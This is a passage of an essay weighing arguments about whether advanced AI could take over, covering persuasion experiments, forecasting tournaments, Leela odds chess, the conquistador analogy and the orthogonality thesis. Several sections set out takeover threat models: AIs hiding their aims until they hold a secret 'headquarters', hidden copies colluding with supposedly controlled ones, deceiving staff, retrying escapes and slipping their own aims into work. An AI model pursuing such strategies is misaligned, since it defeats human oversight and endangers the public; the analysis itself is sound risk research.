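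Grace also doubts whether the important tasks can be done much better than humans do them. If forks are already 95% as good as they can be, a designer who thinks twice as fast can't make a fork that is twice as good. She imagines a future in which superhuman prosecutors face superhuman defence lawyers and trials turn out much as before. In this future, science has a brief golden age and then stays extremely fast only in fields where, unlike in medicine, thinking was the main bottleneck.

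A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that a mind could be much more capable than humans even if some things are impossible for any mind. He expects an AI will eventually be able to do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI might still be unable to forecast next month's weather, but it's hard to see how that would help us in a conflict with it. However, its advantage over us would be far larger than the small one at issue here.

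### Trust, property and law

Laws and customs favour people over AI systems. An AI can't own property or vote, and the money it earns goes to its owner. This is a problem for the part of Karnofsky's argument in which the copies use their income to buy more hardware, because people would own that hardware and could decide what runs on it. Grace thinks AIs that are moderately more competent than people would probably sell their work in the ordinary economy, as households do, rather than build up their own stock of technology.

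AI systems are also risky to employ. A slightly misaligned one does the job slightly wrong, and even a perfectly aligned one is a risk if nobody can check that it is aligned. Where trust is important, Grace expects employers to prefer people using simpler tools unless the AI is much better.

These protections work only while people maintain them. Grace mentions that an AI employed to write advertisements could do the job well while slipping in material that furthers its own aims. She also imagines a world full of untrusted but very persuasive AIs that claim to be an oppressed minority, with a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power. AI's ability to persuade people is therefore important to her argument, and it is one of the few parts that researchers have tested.

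### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the most influential version of this criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. In their view, humans are special because they can use tools, and AI is one of those tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it.

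"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which is normal without being harmless or dull. The paper argues that a more capable model doesn't change society by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to adapt, which can take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology. Each stage gives people a chance to decide what AI may do. Most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

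Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that he and his colleagues expect AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that calculations about its limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even a self-improving AI would face the same external obstacles.

Their account is convincing for tools that people must choose to adopt, but less so for a system that takes what it hasn't been given. They write that AI's risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its models, and it didn't depend on any customer adopting them.

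Narayanan and Kapoor also make testable predictions. They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI could far outperform people, as it does in chess. They predict that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

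Alexander objects that evolution on the African savanna didn't select for accurate forecasting, so humans are unlikely to be near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they meant humans with aids such as training, better polls and AI itself, all of which improve human forecasting. They think expert teams with fairly simple software can achieve almost all the accuracy that is possible.

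### The test of persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. For comparison, some people chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

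The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did. Every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
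| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had even chosen the topics, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Forty-three debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their average effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits cut its checkable factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. The AI's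 advantage in this case seems to come from how much it could write, with little sign that it understood people better.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

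These results are hard to reconcile with the general idea that people are already close to the limit of persuasion, but they don't quite meet the terms of the prediction. The debaters and canvassers were trained humans, and the AI's lead over them was large enough to call meaningful. However, supporting a policy is not acting against one's own interest, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is at most a very mild case of it, far short of an engineer being persuaded to hand over access to a data centre.

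The humans also worked alone. The platform didn't let them paste text or type while they waited for a reply, so they couldn't use prepared answers. A team that split the research and writing and had a file of ready-made paragraphs might overcome much of the speed disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this kind of opponent in their prediction, but the experiments didn't include one.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign to win people over permanently would probably need many conversations, which an AI can easily have.

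The experiments count more strongly against Grace's hope that distrust will hold AI back. People's sense that their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

### The test of forecasting

An AI has also won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cups are open tournaments, lasting a few months, on a website where people give probabilities for future events. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will.

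A tournament win is weaker evidence than it sounds, because good forecasters can differ very little in accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose that, on all the available evidence, an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of

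0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Nobody can do better than this without new information, a limit Narayanan and Kapoor call "irreducible error". Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, which is hardly worse. Over 50 independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster would still get the better score about one time in five.

So an AI could win a cup without being *meaningfully* better than the people it beat. The prediction was also about geopolitical events, and above all about trained teams with software, while a cup covers mixed subjects and is open to anyone. Still, the win makes it hard to argue that AI forecasters are clearly worse than good human ones. A decisive test would need several hundred geopolitical questions and a practised human team free to use its own tools.

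### Physical bottlenecks

Software cannot do physical work by itself, and much of the world's work happens in factories, laboratories and mines. Karnofsky replied in his 2022 essay that AIs could get people to act for them, or operate robots and military equipment remotely.

His critics can answer that this takes time. New products and weapons need prototypes, tests and manufacturing, and often regulatory approval. Hundreds of millions of new researchers would produce designs much faster than anyone could build them. Karnofsky has suggested elsewhere that the first developer of human-level AI might be ahead of its rivals for only about six months to two years, which is short compared with the time many products take to reach the market. The developer could borrow against its future inventions, but money can't eliminate delays such as clinical trials.

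This is a good objection to the idea that a huge AI workforce would transform the economy within a year. It does less to rule out a takeover, because AIs that wanted power could try to seize factories and weapons that already exist. The AIs would then need people to run the power stations and chip factories until robots could, and those people could refuse.

### Switching it off

People could also turn a dangerous AI off. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI systems under control even if the systems' goals are wrong, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

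Karnofsky replies that AIs might keep quiet until their servers were out of people's reach, in what he calls an "AI headquarters". He expects warning signs but doubts they would save us. Revolutions have warning signs too, but people can still start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

His own numbers make the headquarters less plausible. Running 300 million copies would take all the hardware that trained the model, which is too much to hide. A secret site with 1% of it could run 3 million copies, but people would still have the other 99%. The plan therefore works best if the copies that people think they control are secretly on the same side as the hidden ones.

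Rivalry between countries could make it easier for an AI to set up a headquarters. If governments come to treat AI as a weapon, they may put it in sites that have their own power supply, are protected against missiles and hackers, and are staffed by isolated people who are very loyal to their country. An AI that won over or deceived the staff would already have its headquarters.

Experience so far doesn't clearly favour either side. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but the company they attacked soon stopped them. Neither company had to switch off a system that its customers depended on, which would be a much harder decision.

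### Many AIs with different owners

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, perhaps each will stop the others' systems from taking over. Karnofsky thinks this is reasonable protection against a single country or company with a dangerous weapon. But if AIs in general had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate against us, what would matter is their combined strength relative to humanity's, not how many owners they had.

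The weak point is the assumption that the AIs would be willing to cooperate with each other. Karnofsky says little about world politics in his scenario for 2036. The training run he assumes would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output, so governments would very likely help to pay for it and want to supervise the result. The United States and China would probably each be building AI to defeat the other's, and either might sabotage or attack a rival that was about to succeed. It is hard to picture AIs from both countries quietly forming an alliance under these conditions.

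But the same rivalry could also make the AIs more dangerous. A country that is behind has little reason to be careful, and it may catch up fastest by copying or stealing the leader's model. The AIs on both sides would then have the same faults and possibly the same goals. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry about persuasion. If both sides in a political contest rely on the same few models, the companies that make them can influence the outcome by deciding what the models will argue for. If a company had lost control of its model without knowing it, the model would have that influence instead.

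Grace's last argument compares AI with corporations. A large corporation can do far more than any one person, pursues goals that don't match humanity's, and seeks power. The usual argument for AI risk would seem to prove that corporations will destroy us, which we generally don't believe. She anticipates the answer that corporations are made of people, who can rein them in. If that is what protects us, people who make the argument about AI should say so and not rely on superior ability alone. It also suggests watching for corporations that replace their employees with copies of a single model, because they would no longer need those employees to go along with something monstrous.

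## How far skill makes up for fewer resources: chess and conquest

Karnofsky and his critics disagree partly about how far skill can make up for a lack of money, weapons and allies. This is usually hard to measure, but chess is an exception because players have numerical skill ratings and a stronger player can start without a piece, a countable loss of resources. The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s, in which small forces defeated far larger ones, are a much rougher test.

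### What a rating difference means

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which go up after better results than expected and down after worse ones. A grandmaster usually has a rating of 2500 or more, and the best programs are above 3500. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Each 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten.

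For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E is about 0.64. If we ignore draws, the stronger player wins 64% of single games. That player needs 13 wins to take a best-of-25 match, and the chance of doing so is about 93%. The chance is higher for a match than for a single game because luck tends to even out over many games.

In the 2026 world championship match in Geneva, the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, is rated 2782 and the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, 2710, according to Kommersant's *Без сомнений в узбеке*. The 72-point gap gives Sindarov an expected score of about 60%, or 4.2 points from seven games. After seven games, the halfway mark, he had 4.5 points from two wins and five draws, according to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026).

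Repetition helps the stronger side when the contests are separate, no single loss is final, and the overall tally decides who wins. Much of business is like this. A trading firm slightly better than its rivals can make thousands of small bets and expect to come out ahead. If one irreversible contest decides everything, the weaker side in the 100-point example has a 36% chance of winning instead of 7%.

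Repetition can also help the weaker side if it needs to win only once. A player rated 400 points lower scores about 9% per game. Ignoring draws, that player has about a 61% chance of winning at least one game out of ten. So if an AI could keep trying to escape after each failure, people might eventually lose to it even if they were better at the contest. If they shut it down for good after its first failure, it would have only the 9% chance from a single attempt.

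### An ordinary player against Stockfish

In chess, the stronger player gives "odds" by starting without a piece. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried to find out what odds he would need to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. He was responding to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and argued that the details didn't matter because the amateur can't expect to win.

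By his own estimate, titotal's rating was about 1100, against 3549 for Stockfish. The Elo formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million in an even game, though he warns that it is crude for gaps this large. He won 9 games out of 10 when Stockfish played without its queen, about half when it played without both bishops, and about 2% when it played without a rook. With the rook missing, it took him some 20 games to get even a draw. He lost every game he tried when Stockfish was missing only a knight.

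With the extra queen, titotal tried to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. On the usual scale, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. Stockfish therefore started with 30 points and titotal with 39, a lead of 30%. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 18 and 27, so the lead grows to 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with.

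An extra rook helped much less because a rook starts in the corner and usually matters most late in the game. Early in each game, titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time he could use the rook he had usually lost most of his lead. People might have the same difficulty with an AI, because armies and police forces are of little use until somebody knows there is an enemy and where it is.

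Using an advantage also takes skill. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even with an extra queen, because he gave pieces away. He quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a player of international master strength (rated roughly 2400), about 600 to a player rated around 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

Among competent chess players, a small edge in skill is valuable when resources are equal but doesn't make up for much of a shortage. Kaufman values a knight at about three pawns at the start of a game. If a knight is worth 1,000 rating points to a master, as in his first figure, then a pawn is worth very roughly 330, and a 100-point edge in skill makes up for about a third of a pawn. The same edge wins a long match on equal terms 93% of the time.

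Titotal concludes from his experiment that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. That is surely right, but it doesn't establish where the limit is, and later games showed that Stockfish was a poor guide to that limit.

### A program trained to play from behind

Stockfish looks for the moves that work best against perfect replies. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against such replies, so its search gives it little basis for choosing the ones a human would find confusing. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be beaten in the long run, but also gains nothing from an opponent who picks rock too often.

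Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on the ideas behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, has versions for games in which it starts a piece down. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that their neural networks trained against a model of how people play, so they learned to exploit human mistakes. The grandmaster Sadler writes that in this kind of chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best move. The program often has to sacrifice even more pieces to have a chance of winning.

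The training seems to have helped a lot. In March 2024 an ordinary version of Leela played the grandmaster David Navara without a knight and lost 7–3 in fast games, while a version with the special training later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5 to 4.5 (VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*). Without a queen, the ordinary version played like someone rated about 1800 on the website Lichess, where ratings run higher than official ones (Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*). By December 2025 a human needed to be close to international master strength to break even with the queenless version in blitz (chess with only a few minutes per player).

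The handicap that let titotal win nine games out of ten would have been far too small against this opponent. Some of the difference comes from the speed of blitz, but most of it probably comes from the training. Stockfish was already far better than any human at chess, but it lacked information about the mistakes humans make. An AI that had learned from human writing and behaviour would have a great deal of that information.

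The main results against strong players follow. The times show how long the human had for the whole game, plus the time added for each move. Leela played fast in all of them.

| Leela started without | Human opponents | Human's time | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 60 min + 30 s | 8 | 44% |
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 min + 10 s | 18 | 83% |
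| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, then world no. 2 | 3 min + 2 s | 16 | 88% |
| A rook | Club players and masters in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | 31 | 71% |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 59 | 75% |
| A queen, in exchange for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 min + 1 s | 34 | 41% |

The Jerusalem games, in November 2025, are the most careful test. The organizers offered prize money for wins and draws, and they gathered the players in one club, which made cheating difficult. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela, playing without a rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against humans with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, that 71% score implies that Leela played at a rating of about 2321, 155 points higher, while playing up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. But 12 of the 17 humans who faced this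 handicap were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings do.

No human whose accuracy was below 97% beat Leela in these games, and some lost with an accuracy above 90%, as measured by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Leela complicated the position until its opponent overlooked something, and then usually won as the opponent made more small errors.

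Since February 2025, Leela has won 39 blitz games at rook odds, drawn 11 and lost 9, against opponents whose ratings averaged 2714. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost his rook-odds match by 9.5 to 4.5 and was surprised that the bigger handicap hadn't helped him more. Nakamura's one win and two draws at knight odds were an unusually good result, since other players in the world top 50 had scored 4% in 80 such games without winning one (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*).

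In March 2026 Kaufman, who runs these programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games. Leela started each game without its queen, and the human started without a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games, and Kaufman then gave the humans an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters still failed before Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 to 14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) notes that beating Leela generally took more than 70 moves.

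These figures may make Leela look a little too strong. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which examines games by ordinary users, suggests that people who keep winning get bored and move to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing go on playing. Leela also can't overcome some handicaps. A commenter there, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life, took about nine games to beat it when it lacked both bishops and both knights. The commenter argued that a superior planner gains a lot from having many possible moves, and Leela had too few pieces left to have many.

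### What extra time is worth

The slow games were much closer than the fast ones. Playing without a knight, Leela scored 88% against the world's second-best player when he had three minutes, but only 44% against Benjamin, a 60-year-old with a rating of 2473, when he had an hour. Improvements to Leela can't explain all of this, since it did far better against Lenderman than in its later match with Benjamin.

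For rook odds, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates the difference between blitz and slow play at about 600 Elo points. Over a 40-move game, the Jerusalem players had about 110 minutes each, roughly 25 times as much as the blitz players, who had just over four. If the whole gap is due to time, each doubling of the human's thinking time was worth somewhat more than 125 points. Kaufman's separate guess that tripling the time is worth roughly 200 points implies about the same value per doubling.

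The estimate is rough, because the blitz players and the Jerusalem players were different people. Leela also tends to get better results, relative to rating, against stronger opponents, because it often allows an early draw that weaker players accept. The gap shrinks to about 500 points if we count only the titled players in Jerusalem.

At 125 points per doubling, thinking ten times as fast would be worth about 415 points, enough to score around 92% against an otherwise equal player. This supports the view that speed alone could give an AI a large advantage, at least in a contest that is all thinking. It also suggests that people should try to slow down any conflict with an AI. One programmer objected to Kaufman's challenge that blitz proves nothing, because anyone can blunder at that speed. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) agreed that Leela's level would be several hundred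 points lower in long games, but people might not have an hour to think in a real emergency.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a small force can defeat a much larger one because people in war, unlike chess pieces, often change sides. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he argues against a picture of AI takeover that he considers too simple, in which an AI starts in a laboratory with almost nothing and so would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

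His counterexamples are three campaigns within about thirty years. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and brought down the Aztec empire, and Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire in the 1530s. None of them had overwhelming weapons. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They came close to being wiped out several times.

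In Kokotajlo's account, taking over a country mostly means persuading people to obey you. A conqueror can beat one rival at a time, recruit each rival's followers for the next fight, and present himself as the leader people expect others to follow. Kokotajlo notes that while Cortés was still fighting the Aztecs, 98% of his army were native allies.

A commenter under the talk suggested that conquest might spread like an epidemic, so that past some threshold its extent depends more on how much there is to conquer than on how large the conqueror's advantage is. For example, a hypothetical force of 500 that grows by half with each victory would have nearly 29,000 members after ten victories, while one that shrinks by a tenth each time would have about 174. A small difference in skill could decide whether a force grows or shrinks. If that is right, a small advantage could matter far more in politics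 than in chess.

But this kind of growth has always stopped before anyone conquered the whole world. Another commenter estimated that large premodern empires tended to level off at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and then split in a war of succession within a generation.

### Allies and disease

The 98% figure can also be used against Kokotajlo. If native soldiers made up nearly the whole army, they may deserve most of the credit. Mexico was home to many mutually hostile peoples who looked for allies against the strongest of them. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to want the Aztecs beaten, and they were favoured under Spanish rule afterwards. On this view, Cortés joined a war that local people were ready to fight. The Spanish then took over an existing system of tribute and labour and ran it through local elites.

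This is consistent with Kokotajlo's argument that a newcomer can exploit such divisions. But it limits where the argument applies, because the method requires the defenders to be divided and some of them to think they are using the newcomer. Both conditions could easily hold for AI. A government losing a war might welcome help from a system it doesn't fully trust, much as the Tlaxcalans welcomed Cortés.

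Disease is a more serious problem for the argument. The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox and other European diseases, and epidemics killed enormous numbers of them. An epidemic can destroy a chain of command as well as an army. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, some notes on what he expected to find in the history books, Kokotajlo himself guessed that disease had helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting a civil war. Disease can't explain Afonso's success, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same illnesses. However, his victories mostly gave him ports and control of sea routes, not rule over the countries inland.

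It is also unclear how much of the rest was skill. Much of what we know about the conquests comes from the conquerors' own letters and memoirs. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that these sources portray the native people as childlike to justify what the Spanish did to them. That portrayal would also make the Spanish seem cleverer than they were. Choosing three famous winners also makes small forces look more successful than they usually are. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, which nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too.

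Kokotajlo thinks it mattered that the Spanish had much more experience of meeting unfamiliar peoples than the Aztecs or the Incas did. The Spanish need not have been more intelligent to win. So the conquests are evidence that comparing each side's soldiers and weapons can be a very poor way to predict the winner. They are only indirect evidence about intelligence, since an AI would have no experience of conquering anyone, though it would have read about many people who did.

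### Where the comparisons break down

Both players in a chess game see the whole board and know that they are playing. An AI might keep quiet until it was ready, as Karnofsky expects, so that people didn't know there was a contest. Several commenters raised this objection to titotal's argument, which applies best if people discover a rogue AI early, while they still have nearly all the resources. Cortés and Pizarro could deceive people about their intentions, but they couldn't hide that they had arrived. People can also deceive an AI in ways that no opponent could deceive Leela, for instance by giving the AI a fake chance to escape and watching what it does.

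Leela couldn't invent new chess pieces during a game, and the conquistadors couldn't develop new weapons during their conquests, but an AI might develop new weapons in a long conflict. Kokotajlo thinks that even modest inventions would matter, such as a rifle that fires only when it is pointing at its target. People could also invent things during the conflict, with the help of AI systems they still controlled. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI on our side might defeat a cleverer one that had escaped, if ours had far more resources.

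Leela also learned its tricks by playing a huge number of practice games. An AI could rehearse parts of a takeover, such as breaking into a computer network or persuading one person, but not the whole takeover, unless it had accurate enough simulations.

Finally, the conquistadors could live on the same food and water as the people they attacked, whereas an AI would at first need people to run its power stations and chip factories. Its servers could also be attacked, and titotal argues that intelligence would be little help against an incoming missile. But the conquerors of Mexico also depended on local people, so they left local rulers and workers in place. An AI could try the same approach, and the people running its power stations might not know they were working for it.

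## The case that intelligence does not fix values

An AI's numbers, speed and skill determine what it could do to people, and its final goals determine what it would try to do. Philosophers have long doubted that intelligence alone can make an agent moral, though many people expect a sufficiently clever machine to work out the right morality and follow it. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason can never move people to act unless they already want something.

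In Hume's view, reason discovers what is true and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts or buy more goods. If he cared about neither, a correct total would give him no motive to act. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", and by passions he meant desires and emotions of every kind.

Hume allowed that people can call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, or if the person has picked means that won't work. Someone who wants a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop wanting it once they learn that it isn't. But he thought the fault in such cases lies in the belief. Without such a mistake, he wrote, it would not be unreasonable for someone to let the whole world be destroyed rather than suffer a scratched finger.

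Hume also explained why this seems wrong to so many people. Some desires are calm, such as kindness to children or a general wish for good, and we easily mistake them for reason because we hardly feel them. If he is right, a person who thinks hard about morality and becomes kinder may have been moved by calm desires all along. A machine might do the same thinking without those desires.

### Bostrom's thesis and its hedges

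The orthogonality thesis applies a similar idea to machines. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point is a possible agent. A superintelligence might want to help people, or it might want only to calculate the digits of pi, count the grains of sand on a particular island or make as many paperclips as possible.

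Bostrom's thesis is that "more or less" any level of intelligence could go with "more or less" any final goal. He writes "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, would probably not stay intelligent for long. He also writes "in principle" because the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible. He adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, even for people who knew how to build the intelligent part.

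Bostrom finds support in Hume, but his argument doesn't depend on him. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, an AI might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might even be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

### One planner with two scoring functions

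Suppose a program runs a metalworks for a month and is choosing between three plans. For each plan, it predicts how many paperclips the metalworks would produce and how many operations the local hospital could perform with the instruments the metalworks would make.

| Plan | Expected operations | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| A. Make surgical instruments all month | 800 | 0 |
| B. Make paperclips all month | 0 | 6 million |
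| C. Repair the old furnace, then make both | 700 | 7 million |

Plan C depends on a repair that the program estimates has a 70% chance of working. Success would allow 1,000 operations and 10 million paperclips. If the repair fails, the works will produce nothing. The plan's averages are therefore 700 operations and 7 million paperclips.

The program chooses A if it scores plans by operations and C if it scores them by paperclips. Both versions consider the same plans and make the same predictions. Neither makes an error that the other avoids, and their choices differ only because they maximize different columns.

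Now suppose both versions become more intelligent and find a better way to repair the furnace, which raises the chance of success to 90%. Plan C now offers 900 operations and 9 million paperclips, so both versions choose it. Their values still differ, though an observer might conclude that greater intelligence had made them the same. If both then think of plan D, melting down the hospital's equipment to make 12 million paperclips, only the version that values paperclips will want to carry it out. Bostrom warns that an AI that helps people only as a means to something else may stop as soon as it finds a better means.

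One objection is that the same reasoning would show that a brilliant mind might believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, considers this objection in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article that he edited. He thinks the comparison fails because bad arithmetic would interfere with the rest of an agent's thinking, while a strange preference needn't. A planner that prefers paperclips can predict the results of its actions as well as any other, but one that added wrongly would make worse predictions and so get worse results by its own standard, whatever that standard was.

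The example is an easy case because the scoring function is separate from the rest of the system. People don't have a scoring function that someone could take out and replace, and neither do many AI systems, including neural networks. The thesis needs other support for minds like these.

### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis. He admits that Bostrom's version is false if taken literally, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He argues for this first in theory, then for human-level AI that people could build, and finally for superintelligence.

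His theoretical case begins with AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described mathematically. AIXI considers every computer program consistent with its observations so far. It gives an *n*-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI can't be built because it would need infinite computing power, but its design works equally well with any reward.

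This is weaker evidence about goals like making paperclips than it seems. Yudkowsky notes that a computable variant of AIXI can have goals only about what reaches its senses, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to give it the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world.

Armstrong extends the argument from ideal agents to physically possible ones by imagining that an agent like AIXI is given some goal G and told to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue G. If it succeeded, that AI would be possible, even though its designer is not. Anyone who thinks no such AI is possible must say that the designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to succeed.

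These would be bold claims, but the thought experiment doesn't refute them. If no efficient agent with goal G can exist, even a perfect designer won't find one. Armstrong may not need to refute them, though. In an earlier online draft, also called *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people who expect a smart AI to be moral to give positive arguments for their view.

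For human-level AI, he starts from the goals people already have, which range from a saint's to a serial killer's. A digital copy of a person's brain would presumably share that person's goals. He widens the range by pointing out that someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task. An AI could similarly combine a capable planner, whose overriding goal is to survive, with a much simpler part that measures progress towards G and erases the planner if progress stops. The whole system would then pursue G.

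This design seems fragile because a clever planner might well outwit a simple guard, just as a hostage looks for ways to disarm the gunman. Armstrong expects that a planner anything like a human would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages and employees sometimes do. It's less clear why a machine would do this, even if people might.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it comes to superintelligence, because the process people use to create one, such as letting an AI repeatedly improve itself, might not be able to produce every goal. He distinguishes two ways the thesis could then fail. Under *incompleteness*, there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. Under *convergence*, every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals, whatever its makers intended.

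People who expect AI to become moral usually have convergence in mind, which is much harder to defend. Designers who wanted an AI with goal G would try to stop its goals from drifting, so convergence requires them to fail even when they know about the danger. Armstrong asks why, if they do fail, the resulting goals would be less varied than the intended ones rather than more varied. He also quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Stockfish is highly skilled but only plays chess, though a program that can do only one thing is weak evidence about general intelligence.

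Armstrong also considers an *Oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask an Oracle what each action would lead to, then choose the best one for G. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. A believer in convergence could reply that any real Oracle would have goals of its own and would mislead a questioner whose aims it rejected. But they would then also have to make the bold claim that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers everyone truthfully.

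Armstrong claims only that his arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of AIs that people could build. He says they are weaker against incompleteness than against convergence.

### Working for pay and working for its own sake

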